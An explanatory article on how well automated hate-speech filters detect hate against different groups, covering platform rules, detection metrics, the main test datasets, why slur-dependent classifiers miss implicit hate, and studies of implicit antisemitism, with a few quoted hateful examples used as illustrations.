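# How well hate-speech filters detect hate against different groups, and why filters that rely on slurs miss implicit hate

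## How platforms filter hate speech and how detection is measured

Online platforms use automated filters to find hate speech, which attacks people for their race, religion, disability or a similar trait. Audits by outside researchers show that the share of hate speech these filters catch varies widely by the group attacked, and is much lower when a message contains no slur (a word whose ordinary use insults a group). In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) measured a detection rate of 22% for AutoMod, the moderation tool of the live-streaming site Twitch. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services and found that all of them missed too much implicit hate, which attacks people through stereotypes, jokes or insinuation.

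A figure like 22% means little unless readers know what counted as hate, which part of the filter produced the result, and what mix of messages the test used.

### What the rules forbid

Platforms' hate-speech rules forbid attacks on people based on certain listed traits, called protected characteristics. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions", so a user may, within limits, insult a religion but not its followers. In this example, religion is the protected characteristic and the followers are the target group. General rudeness, such as swearing at a stranger about their driving, is not hate speech.

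The lists of protected traits overlap considerably but differ in places. Meta lists race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, caste, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. It counts age only when the attack also mentions another listed trait, and it protects refugees and migrants only from the most severe attacks, such as comparisons with insects. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists age and immigration status without those conditions. It also lists caste, veteran status and victims of major violent events, but not serious disease. *Hate speech*, a policy of YouTube's parent company, Google, also covers any other characteristic tied to systemic discrimination. Neither Meta nor YouTube lists political views.

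Platforms also change their lists of protected characteristics. *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) traced the rules of eight platforms back to their beginnings and found that the average number of protected characteristics had more than doubled since 2010. According to The Future of Free Speech, the project behind the comparison, Snapchat's list grew to include socio-economic status, weight and pregnancy. But in 2025 YouTube removed the words "gender identity and expression" from its list, a change that Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules has trans rights* (2025) described as a quiet update.

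How hate speech is defined affects how much of it there is to detect. Two studies sampled tweets from the same day, 21 September 2022. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted attacks on political groups as hate and found that hate made up an average of 0.7% of tweets. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) applied Twitter's own rule of the time, which covered traits such as race, religion and gender, and found 0.29%. The definition cannot explain the whole gap, because the samples also differ (the higher average includes a separate sample from India, where the share was 1.7%). But it probably explains much of the gap, because political attacks made up 66% of all hate in *HATEDAY*'s German sample.

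Researchers who build test sets seldom adopt the platform's rules. *HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 papers that introduced hate-speech datasets and found that only 8% of them, about three papers, matched the rules of the site that supplied the data. A test can therefore count a message as hate speech the filter missed, even though the platform permits it.

### The path of one message

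A comment typed into a Twitch stream's chat may never appear there. Shukla and colleagues found that some of their test messages appeared neither in the chat nor in the moderators' queue, and that most of these contained particular slurs. They suspect that Twitch has a platform-wide blocklist, a list of words or phrases that it blocks wherever they occur. Streamers can add their own blocklists.

A blocklist is easy to run and predictable, but it matches strings of letters regardless of how the writer uses them. For *Hate of the Nation*, a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, researchers collected 3.14 million public messages from August 2022 that contained at least one of 334 keywords associated with hate speech. They classed 422,681 of them, about 13%, as plausibly hateful. A platform that had blocked every match would have been wrong roughly seven times out of eight, and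 would still have missed any hate that used none of the keywords.

If a comment gets past the lists, a classifier, which is a statistical model trained on labelled examples, scores how likely the text is to be hateful. Twitch's AutoMod filters by category, including disability, misogyny, and race, ethnicity or religion, and the streamer sets how strictly to filter each on a scale from 0 to 4. Sites without their own model can use one through a moderation API, a commercial service that returns scores for the text they send. The best known is Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, which was processing 500 million requests a day by 2021.

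A filter treats a message as hateful when its score is above a chosen threshold. With a moderation API, the customer usually sets that threshold. The site also decides what to do with messages above it. Hartmann and colleagues describe how a site with little money may delete them all, while others send flagged messages to a human moderator along with the score, or have moderators review only the doubtful cases close to the threshold. Jigsaw itself advises against full automation. Instead of deleting a post, a site can attach a warning, restrict the post by age or country, or stop recommending it.

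Twitch's AutoMod holds back comments it flags and highlights the suspect words for the streamer's moderators, who allow or deny each comment. On YouTube, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, automated systems flag content, human reviewers check it, and YouTube uses the reviewers' decisions to train the systems.

An audit may test one of these stages or the whole chain. Researchers who query a moderation API learn how the classifier and its threshold behave, but not whether moderators would have corrected its mistakes.

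### Hits, misses and false alarms

If 70 of 10,000 posts are hateful, the prevalence is 0.7%, the average that Tonneau and colleagues found in their random samples of tweets. A filter's detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of truly hateful posts that it flags. With a detection rate of 60%, a filter would catch 42 of the 70 hateful posts and miss 28, a miss rate of 40%.

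Suppose also that the filter has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it mistakenly flags 5% of harmless posts. It would then flag about 497 of the 9,930 harmless posts, bringing the total flagged to about 539, of which only 42 are hateful. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is about 8%.

Researchers could test the same filter on 10,000 posts, half of them hateful. They often build test sets this way to balance the two classes.

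| | Everyday posts, 0.7% hateful | Test set, 50% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 42 of 70 | 3,000 of 5,000 |
| Hateful posts missed | 28 | 2,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | about 497 of 9,930 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 92% |

The filter is identical in both columns, with the same detection rate and the same false positive rate. Only the prevalence differs. With prevalence *p*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the relation is

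precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. At the 2026 study's prevalence of 0.29%, this filter's precision would drop to about 3%. For half of its flags to be correct at 0.7% prevalence, it could wrongly flag at most 42 of the 9,930 harmless posts, a false positive rate of about 0.4%.

Accuracy, the share of all posts that a filter sorts correctly, is nearly useless here. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.3% accurate on the everyday posts, compared with about 95% for the filter in the example.

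Real filters show a drop of this kind. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available models on three kinds of text and reported average precision, which summarises a model's precision across its possible thresholds. It was 87.2% on short sentences written to probe specific abilities, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. One reason for the drop is that hateful tweets are rare. A model that assigned scores at random would have an average precision of about 0.7% on such tweets, so 9.4% is poor but well above chance. Another reason is that everyday posts include text that is offensive but not hateful. Tweets of this kind outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by 2.5 to 19 times depending on the language, and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each.

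"Truly hateful" always means that human annotators judged a post hateful. In the 2026 study, three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the errors counted against a filter are therefore posts on which people disagree.

The proactive rate that platforms publish differs from all of these measures. It is the share of removed content that the platform found before any user reported it, so it leaves out hate that stayed online.

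### Moving the threshold

A platform that thinks 28 misses are too many can lower the threshold. The filter then flags everything it flagged before, plus the posts that score between the new threshold and the old one. Some of those extra posts will be hateful and others harmless, so the detection rate and the false positive rate usually both rise. One of them may stay the same, but neither can fall.

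How bad the trade-off is depends on the filter. If a lower threshold raised the detection rate in the example from 60% to 80% and the false positive rate from 5% to 15%, the filter would catch 56 hateful posts instead of 42, but it would also flag almost a thousand more harmless posts. A strict threshold with a detection rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag only about 50 harmless posts, but it would miss 49 of the 70 hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues tried different thresholds for the best available classifier in each of eight languages and found none that gave both high precision and a high detection rate.

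Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so comparing two filters at one setting each can be misleading. Researchers therefore also report a measure that does not depend on the threshold, usually AUC. This is the "area under the curve" that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. AUC is the chance that the filter gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring would get 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

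AUC can rank two filters differently from detection rate. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective and Google's own moderation service on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit, machine-written statements about minority groups, using a sample that was half hateful. The two services had almost the same accuracy, 61.6% for Perspective and 62.7% for Google's. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hate and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless statements, while Google's service missed 35.5% and wrongly flagged 39.1%. Google's service therefore had a much higher detection rate, but Perspective had the higher AUC, 82.9% compared with 65.0%. Perspective was fairly good at scoring hateful statements above harmless ones, and much of the hate it missed scored below a threshold that was too high for this kind of text. A customer could catch some of it by lowering the threshold. Changing the threshold would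 help Google's service less, because its scores separated hateful and harmless statements poorly.

AUC does not account for prevalence, so a filter can rank tweets well and still be unfit to delete them automatically. In the 2026 study, about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, a respectable ranking. At the prevalence of 0.29%, 10,000 tweets would include about 29 hateful ones, and a moderator who read the 320 highest-scoring tweets would find about 15 of them. That review would be tedious but feasible. Deleting those 320 automatically would remove about 305 tweets that were not hateful.

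## Slurs, implicit hate and coded terms

Much of the argument over what filters miss depends on distinguishing slurs, swear words, identity terms and coded terms, which are easy to confuse. A slur, such as the n-word, is an insulting name for a group, while a swear word is vulgar but names no group. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two insults. "F--- you" attacks one person, but the same words followed by a slur for gay men also attack a group. An identity term is a neutral word for a group, such as "gay" or "Jewish", and appears in news reports and dating profiles as well as in abuse. A coded term looks innocent but has a hateful meaning for insiders. For example, antisemites put triple brackets around a name to mark the person as Jewish.

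For *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), people highlighted the words that made a post hateful or merely offensive, and they marked identity terms as well as slurs and insults. In the offensive posts, the three most frequently highlighted content words were a slur for disabled people, a gendered insult and "white". In the hateful posts, they were two slurs and "moslems", an old spelling of "Muslims".

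### Slurs without hate, and hate without slurs

Whether a message contains a slur and whether it is hateful are separate questions, and together they give four cases.

| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a slur | "Get out of our town, you f-----" | "He called me a f----- on the bus and nobody said a word" |
| Contains no slur | "He only got the job because he is black" | "Our new manager is gay and his husband is a baker" |

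The hateful example without a slur comes from *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* by Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), who label it as hate because it links being Black to a lack of ability.

People use slurs without hate when they report abuse, argue against it, or reclaim a word used against their own group. Reclaimed use is hard to recognise from the text alone. Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether the writer of each post seemed to belong to the group it mentioned. The annotators agreed 94% of the time, but largely because almost all their answers were "no". After a correction for chance, agreement was only 0.17.

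Some hate speech is explicit even though it contains no slur, such as "[Group] are disgusting and should all leave". Implicit hate avoids open abuse as well as slurs. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, define it as hate in "coded or indirect language". Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, add phrasing that is harmful only in context. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, use a cruder test, treating text as implicit if it contains no profanity or slurs, which they check against a word list.

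How common implicit hate appears to be depends heavily on how it is defined. DynaHate is a dataset of texts that trained annotators wrote to fool a classifier, and 83.3% of it is implicit by the word-list test. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset, also reports the type of hate in hateful entries from the last three of the four rounds. Annotators put only 23% of these entries under "animosity", the category for implicit or subtle abuse, and 66% under "derogation", which covers explicit attacks and insults. The first round had no types, so the two counts do not cover exactly the same entries, but most of the gap is probably open abuse in ordinary words. A filter could do well on such entries and still miss insinuation.

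### Hard cases

In one tweet from Sap and colleagues' data, the writer jokes about being unable to pronounce the names of Korean artists. Annotators judged the tweet offensive but not meant to offend, and wrote that it implies the stereotype that Koreans "have weird names". A joke can still be implicit hate, and ElSherief and colleagues include irony in their categories precisely because hate groups use it to disguise their views. A better test than humour is whether the implied statement attacks the group. "Koreans have weird names" is closer to rudeness than to an attack. A joke implying that Koreans are thieves would be implicit hate, even if the person telling it thought it harmless.

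Some insults never name the group. Wang and colleagues give the example "Just look at the neighborhood's crime rate since they moved in" and label it as hate. The definition covers such a remark only if readers can tell who "they" are, and in another conversation "they" might be the owners of a nightclub. Wang and colleagues also give a more obscure example that compares the Atlantic to a cup of bubble tea, which they read as an allusion to enslaved people thrown overboard, but many readers would see only a silly remark. Researchers can check whether the target is clear by having several people independently write down the group. Sap and colleagues did this and found that annotators named exactly the same group 80.2% of the time, though many of the posts named the group openly.

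Coded terms are harder still, because the innocent use may be far more common than the hateful one. Triple brackets are ordinary punctuation in computer code, so a message that contains them counts as implicit hate only when other evidence, such as the name inside the brackets or the author's other posts, supports that reading. ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed and found coded symbols in 15% of them. Once most readers recognise a code, it works much like a slur.

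Finally, a remark may be hateful only as a reply. "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" is friendly in a conversation about a holiday. Wang and colleagues label it as hate because they read it as an allusion to the persecution of minorities. Few people would dispute that label if the remark were a reply to a Jewish user's post about their family's history. The definition can include such cases if "message" means the message and the conversation around it. However, researchers often label messages without the surrounding conversation. Sap and colleagues filtered replies out of their Twitter data, and Mathew and colleagues dropped posts with links, pictures or videos because annotators might not have been able to see what the post referred to. DynaHate consists of single entries that annotators wrote. A detection rate measured on such data is weak evidence of how well a filter detects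 hate that depends on the post above it.

### Two ways to divide implicit hate

ElSherief and colleagues built the Implicit Hate Corpus mainly from tweets by American hate groups and their followers, and divided its implicit hate into six categories. The shares below are for the 4,153 tweets they categorised before adding more examples of the rarer categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Share |
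|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casting the majority as the real victims of racism | A complaint that "Black lives matter" is racist towards white people | 35% |
| Incitement to violence | Celebrating the in-group's power, or praising hate groups and their ideas | A promise that Germans will rise again, with praise for Hitler | 28% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group with crime, terrorism or other bad traits; Holocaust denial | A question that treats murder as typical of Black people in Chicago | 25% |
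| Inferiority language | Implying that one group is worth less than another | A remark that the best places to live are mostly white | 6% |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | Mock horror that Disney may have to hire Americans | 3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Implied threats to a group's safety, rights or opportunities | A demand to end all non-white immigration | 1% |

The remaining 1% fitted none of the six.

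Some of the category names are misleading. "Incitement to violence", for example, includes tweets that glorify a movement without calling for violence. Irony describes how a tweet makes its point, while the other categories describe the point itself, so a sarcastic tweet about immigrants and crime is both irony and a stereotype. ElSherief and colleagues accept that their categories overlap but count each tweet in only one, so the 3% for irony probably understates how often hate groups are sarcastic.

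The categories are also difficult to apply. In trials, crowd workers agreed on them less than 30% of the time. The researchers then trained three research assistants, whose chance-corrected agreement reached 0.61 and was 0.55 in a later check.

Wang and colleagues divide comments by what a reader needs to know to judge them. The intent of a *shallow* comment, such as the remark about the Black employee, is clear from its wording. A *targeted* comment, such as the bubble tea remark, contains a clue to a person, place, time or event, and the reader has to know what the clue refers to. A *context-dependent* comment is ambiguous until the reader knows the situation. Their example is "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", which could be a compliment or a sneer.

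Wang and colleagues use this division to send each comment to a suitable method. A small, fast classifier handles shallow comments, a language model explains the references in targeted ones, and a more elaborate system infers the missing background for the rest. The researchers therefore sort harmless comments the same way as hateful ones. Agreement among three annotators with experience as moderators ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 across four datasets, two in English and two in Chinese.

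Each scheme often separates comments that the other groups together. "He only got the job because he is black" is shallow and the remark about the neighbourhood's crime rate is targeted, but both could count as stereotypes in the Implicit Hate Corpus. Conversely, a shallow comment could belong to any of the corpus's six categories.

ElSherief and colleagues also disagree with Wang and colleagues about where implicit hate begins. ElSherief's team first separates explicit from implicit hate, then applies its categories only to implicit hate. Wang's team presents all three of its types as implicit hate, but also says that shallow comments may be "explicitly offensive". Some of its shallow examples would probably count as explicit hate under ElSherief's older scheme. One says that Black people should go back to the cotton fields, which is an open attack without a slur.

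Neither scheme has a separate category for coded terms. ElSherief and colleagues discuss them as one reason classifiers fail. Under the newer division, a coded term would presumably be targeted if the reader only had to look it up, and context-dependent if an innocent reading was just as likely. That boundary seems unclear even in Wang and colleagues' own examples. They class the remark about cotton fields as shallow and one that praises a "cotton picker" for skilful movements as context-dependent, although both rely on the same history, possibly because only the first names Black people.

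The six categories describe the harm, so they are more useful to a moderator who has to explain a removal. The newer division is better for working out why a filter missed a message, because it identifies the information the filter lacked.

### The main test sets

Six public datasets recur in this research. Shukla and colleagues tested Twitch's AutoMod on four of them: the Implicit Hate Corpus, ToxiGen, DynaHate and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which Sap and colleagues built. The other two are HateXplain and Civil Comments. Civil Comments consists of reader comments from a commenting platform that closed in 2017 and made them public, according to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023). *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the Civil Comments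 labels.

| Test set | Source of the text | Who labelled it | What the main label means | Groups | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Reddit, Twitter and hate sites | Three crowd workers per post | Offensive to anyone | Open-ended; annotators named 1,414 | 44,671 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Mainly tweets by US hate groups and their followers | Crowd workers, then trained assistants | Explicit hate, implicit hate or neither | Open-ended | 22,584 |
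| ToxiGen | GPT-3, a language model | Nobody for most of it; the label follows the prompt | The prompt contained toxic examples | 13 minority groups | 274,186 |
| DynaHate | Trained annotators | The same team of 20, with expert review | Abuse that targets a group characteristic | 29 suggested identities, plus combinations | 41,255 |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | Three crowd workers per post | Hateful, offensive or normal | Ten | 20,148 |
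| Civil Comments | News sites | About ten raters per comment, sometimes over 100 | Rude enough to make someone leave a discussion | Gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability | About 1.8 million |

How researchers collect texts largely determines which kinds of hate a filter has to handle. For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues combined three existing word lists and collected posts that contained a listed word, so the dataset leaves out hate that uses none of those words. Also, 88% of its hateful posts come from Gab, which Sap and colleagues class as a known hate community.

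ElSherief and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets that hate groups posted from 2015 to 2017. They took the eight largest ideological clusters of hate groups in a report by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks American extremism, and chose the three accounts with the most followers in each. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, used a classifier to remove offensive ones, and then removed every tweet that contained a word from two lists of swear words and hateful terms. Crowd workers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate but still labelled 933 as explicit hate, which is more evidence that abuse can be open without a slur.

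The researchers later added tweets that a classifier had selected, and posts from two other datasets, to fill out the rarer categories in the Implicit Hate Corpus. One of those datasets was SBIC, so results on SBIC and the Implicit Hate Corpus are not entirely independent.

Just under a third of the posts in SBIC come from three Reddit forums for dark, mean or offensive jokes, so a filter may do badly on SBIC simply because it is bad at classifying jokes. Others come from a collection of microaggressions (small, often unintended slights), from earlier Twitter datasets, and from sites such as the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

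Civil Comments is the closest of the six to ordinary conversation. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes the source as independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Borkan and colleagues did not select the whole collection for abuse, and only 8% of the comments are toxic. But they used models to pick some of the 450,000 comments that raters labelled for identity, so that raters would often see groups mentioned.

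The other two sets contain text that nobody posted online. To make ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues gathered toxic and harmless sentences about each group and gave GPT-3 samples of one kind or the other. The model tended to write more sentences of the same kind. The researchers added the best of these to their examples and repeated the process until they had 20 to 50 sentences for each prompt set. For about 5% of the statements, they also used a method called ALICE, in which a hate classifier helps to choose each next word. ALICE aims to produce text that the classifier gets wrong, so it favours words that the classifier scores as harmless when the prompt is toxic, and as toxic when the prompt is harmless.

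ToxiGen labels each statement according to the prompt that produced it, so some labels are wrong. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate statements from 62 toxic prompts. The raters agreed that the output was toxic for about 42 of the prompts without ALICE and 25 with it. For harmless prompts, over 90% of outputs matched the label with or without ALICE. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the "hate" a filter misses on ToxiGen is not hateful. The researchers also made a smaller test set of 792 statements, each rated by three people, which avoids this problem.

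To build DynaHate, Vidgen and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 earlier datasets and asked annotators to write messages that it would misclassify. They added these messages to the training data, trained a better classifier and repeated the process, for four rounds in all. In the last three rounds, half of the entries are copies of other entries with a small edit that reverses the label, such as changing the target from Black people to the local council. These pairs make it hard for a filter to succeed by recognising words alone. They also make DynaHate harder to classify than everyday text, by design.

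The labels differ as much as the texts do. Two of the six sets use a main label other than hate. In SBIC it is offensiveness, so a post that calls one person a moron counts even though it attacks no group. Annotators recorded separately whether a post was about a group. Shukla and colleagues generally counted an SBIC post as hateful only if every annotator had found it offensive, which removes doubtful cases but not personal insults. In Civil Comments the main label is toxicity, which includes plain rudeness. Raters also marked several narrower categories, of which "identity attack" is the nearest to hate speech.

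HateXplain has separate labels for hateful and offensive posts, but people find the two hard to tell apart. For 919 posts, the three annotators each chose a different label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a later review of the 597 test posts, out of 1,922, where a new model's prediction differed from the official label. Two researchers found problems in 335 of them, or 17% of all test posts, including posts labelled "normal" that insulted people for their identity. The review may have missed errors in posts where the prediction and the label matched.

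The group labels in Civil Comments record which groups a comment mentions, not which group it attacks. Borkan and colleagues found that 28% of comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, but such a comment may be toxic because it insults a politician who opposes same-sex marriage. In DynaHate and SBIC, annotators recorded the target of the comment.

Hate-speech datasets leave out some groups and have few examples of others. Vidgen and colleagues excluded hate against men, white people and heterosexuals, and Hartvigsen and colleagues left out majority groups. HateXplain's ten groups include white people but not disabled people. DynaHate has 2,278 hateful entries about Black people and 575 about disabled people, while ToxiGen has roughly 10,000 toxic statements for each of its groups, including separate sets for mental and physical disability. The Implicit Hate Corpus had too few examples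 per group for Shukla and colleagues to compare groups.

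## Why filters built on words miss implicit hate

The usual explanation for why filters miss implicit hate is a short argument:

1. The filter's decision depends mainly on whether a message contains certain words, above all slurs and swear words.
2. Implicit hate does not contain those words.
3. Therefore the filter misses most implicit hate.

A filter that relies on certain words will miss implicit hate if it lets through most messages without those words. Any usable filter has to let them through, because nearly all such messages are harmless. Implicit hate lacks these words almost by definition, since many researchers call hate implicit when a word list finds nothing in it. The claim that filters depend so heavily on words is the one that needs evidence.

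A blocklist looks for particular words, so it catches hate that contains none of them only by accident. Nobody tells a trained classifier to look for slurs, and it could in principle learn to recognise an insinuation. Yet classifiers can behave much like blocklists. When Shukla and colleagues added slurs to hateful messages that Twitch's AutoMod had let through, it blocked them. This is probably due in large part to the posts that classifiers learn from.

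### How classifiers come to depend on words

Researchers rarely collect training posts at random because so few posts are abusive. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At those rates, a team would have to label about 33,000 to a million random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. Most teams instead search for words that tend to accompany abuse and label the posts they find.

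In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) checked three datasets against a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words.

| Dataset | How its makers found posts | Abusive posts | Abusive posts with a listed word | Harmless posts with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Searched for slurs, then added other posts by the same users | 1,430 | 98% | 96% |
| Founta | Drew a random sample, then favoured negative posts and listed words | 4,965 | 54% | 8% |
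| AbuseEval | Searched for milder phrases such as "you are" and "gun control" | 2,927 | 26% | 6% |

The Davidson dataset contains only 22 abusive posts without a listed word, far too few to learn from. Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, on each of the three datasets. Each time, it tended to label posts without a listed word as harmless, whether or not they were abusive. It did much better on implicit abuse in AbuseEval, which has 2,163 examples of it and, unlike the other two datasets, more abusive posts than merely offensive ones. This suggests much of the weakness comes from the data.

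In the Founta dataset, a listed word is a strong sign of abuse, and BERT often flagged harmless posts that contained one. It made this mistake less often on the Davidson dataset, where the training data included thousands of harmless posts with such words. Those examples did not help it detect implicit abuse, since a classifier can learn that slurs are sometimes harmless without learning to recognize hate that contains no slurs.

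Researchers can get more implicit abuse by searching for topics instead of slurs, but then the classifier may latch on to the topic. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer compared six datasets and found that the share of abusive posts with an openly abusive word ranged from 32.7% to 76.9%. The three datasets whose makers had chosen the topics had the lowest shares. Classifiers generally scored worse on these, as one would expect, but there was an exception. On a dataset of sexist and racist tweets by Waseem and Hovy, a standard classifier reached an F1 score of 80.5 out of 100, although only 44.4% of the abusive tweets contained an abusive word. (F1 combines precision and detection rate.)

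The classifier was relying on words about football. Many of the sexist tweets attacked women who worked as football commentators, so words like "football", "sport" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. When the researchers collected 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport, the classifier flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive. Its apparent skill at detecting implicit abuse also did not carry over to the other five datasets, where its F1 score fell to between 53 and 62. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, where most abuse was explicit, scored 86 on the Founta tweets because the abusive words it had learned were also used there.

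Some newer datasets have the same flaw. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) found in *Implicitly Abusive Language* that in SBIC, a collection that draws on joke forums and hate sites, 67.3% of posts with the word "woman" were abusive, as were 87.8% of those with "Muslim" and 93.8% of those with "Jew". A classifier could therefore score well by flagging every mention of Jews. Deleting the group names would not solve this, because other words in a post often reveal the group. Most of SBIC's jokes are also a question followed by a short answer, and more than 80% of posts with that pattern are abusive, so a classifier could seem to understand abusive humour when it had only learned to spot the format.

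These experiments used research classifiers, but Hartmann and colleagues found similar problems in the commercial services they audited, which may have been trained on better data. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raises or lowers a score. The services relied disproportionately on identity terms and had difficulty detecting hate that mentioned no group or described one without naming it. Positive words such as "lucky", "strong" and "brave" pushed scores towards harmless, so hate phrased as a compliment was harder to detect.

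Much implicit hate names its target, so a filter that reacts to identity terms will catch some of it, but will also flag some harmless posts about the same group. The argument that word-based filters miss implicit hate is strongest when the hate contains neither a slur nor the group's name.

### How one filter can protect two groups unequally

Suppose that a share *s* of the hateful messages against a group contains a listed word. The filter detects a share *a* of those messages and a share *b* of the rest. Its overall detection rate for hate against that group is

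*R* = *s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*b*.

Suppose a filter with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05 screens 1,000 hateful messages against each of two groups. Half of the messages against group A contain a listed word, compared with only a tenth of those against group B.

| | Group A (*s* = 0.5) | Group B (*s* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, with a listed word | 475 of 500 | 95 of 100 |
| Caught, without a listed word | 25 of 500 | 45 of 900 |
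| Detection rate *R* | 50% | 14% |

The filter has no rule about either group and catches slurs against both equally well. Group B still gets less than a third of the protection Group A gets, because the people who attack Group B use listed words less often.

The formula is equivalent to *R* = *b* + *s*(*a* − *b*). The difference *a* − *b* measures how much the filter depends on listed words. Here it is 0.9, and the two groups differ by 0.4 in *s*, so their detection rates differ by 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percentage points. If the filter caught hate equally well with and without listed words, *s* would not affect *R*.

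If the filter caught every message with a listed word, its detection rate for group B would rise only from 14% to 14.5%. If it instead caught half of the messages without a listed word, the rate would rise to 54.5% for group B and 72.5% for group A.

Yin and Zubiaga's counts give real values of *s*, though for abuse in general rather than hate against a particular group. With the same *a* and *b*, the filter would catch 94% of the abuse in the Davidson dataset, 53% in Founta and 28% in AbuseEval. A company that tested its filter only on Davidson would overestimate how much abuse it would catch in data like the other two.

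The example assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for both groups. In practice, a list may include nearly every slur against one group but few of the slurs against another, which could widen or narrow the gap.

### How much antisemitism is implicit

Several teams have tried to measure how much antisemitic language is implicit. The largest effort is Decoding Antisemitism, a project at the Technical University of Berlin whose researchers annotated comments on mainstream news in English, French and German. They chose news events likely to provoke antisemitism and read the comments in order, without relying on slurs to find antisemitic ones. A sample collected by searching for slurs would make antisemitism look more explicit than it is.

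The *Decoding Antisemitism Report*, a summary by the project's funder, the Alfred Landecker Foundation, covers German comments on subjects such as criminal proceedings against former concentration camp employees. The researchers judged 25% of 3,780 comments antisemitic, almost all of them implicitly so. According to the foundation's *First Decoding Antisemitism Report*, 15.2% of 1,244 British comments on stories about the financier George Soros were antisemitic, and the extent became visible only when the team analysed metaphors and allusions.

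*Decoding Antisemitism in European Online Discourses* (Becker, 2024) also reports that most antisemitic comments under moderate news outlets seem to be implicit. Becker, who led the project, expects extremist forums to be blunter, since nobody there has to disguise their views. But implicit antisemitism is common on the fringe too. *Hidden in plain sight* (Weinberg, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studied two forums popular with followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, both of which Reddit had shut down. Only a small fraction of members posted overt antisemitism, while more than a third posted implicit content, according to UC Irvine's *Multi-university study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025). Those are shares of users, so we can't work out from them what share of the antisemitic posts was implicit.

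*How toxic is antisemitism?* (Mihaljević and Steffen, 2023) reports the types of antisemitism found in 3,642 German posts from the pandemic, along with a filter's scores. About 3,200 of the posts came from Telegram channels that spread conspiracy theories or criticised the government's measures. About 19% of all the posts expressed or discussed antisemitism. Of those on Telegram, nearly all endorsed it, and 49% were "encoded", meaning they attacked supposed elites through antisemitic codes or stereotypes without mentioning Jews or Israel. Another 37% were explicit, and 13% misused the Holocaust, for example by comparing pandemic rules to Nazi persecution.

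Perspective gave the explicit posts a median score of 0.83 for "identity attack" and the encoded ones 0.53. At a threshold of 0.7, it would have flagged more than half of the explicit posts and missed more than half of the encoded ones. The encoded posts still tended to score higher than posts unrelated to antisemitism, which had a median of 0.33. The explicit and encoded medians also include posts that criticised antisemitism, which generally scored higher than posts that endorsed it. In one pair of sentences on a similar topic, the critical one scored above 0.9 and the antisemitic one below 0.2.

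The implicit share can also change within days. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, open celebration of violence spread even in comments under moderate news outlets. *Decoding Antisemitism* (Becker, Ascone and colleagues, 2024) found that in the first week, 27% of antisemitic comments in its British sample and 55% in its French sample affirmed the attacks. Later that month, commenters gradually returned to older themes, such as claims about Jewish power. *Decoding Antisemitism Online* (Becker, Blatter and Stanevich, 2025) describes more denial and irony in YouTube comments on an antisemitic double murder in Washington in May 2025. A filter that depends on words might therefore seem to improve during a crisis and get worse afterwards, even if nobody changes it.

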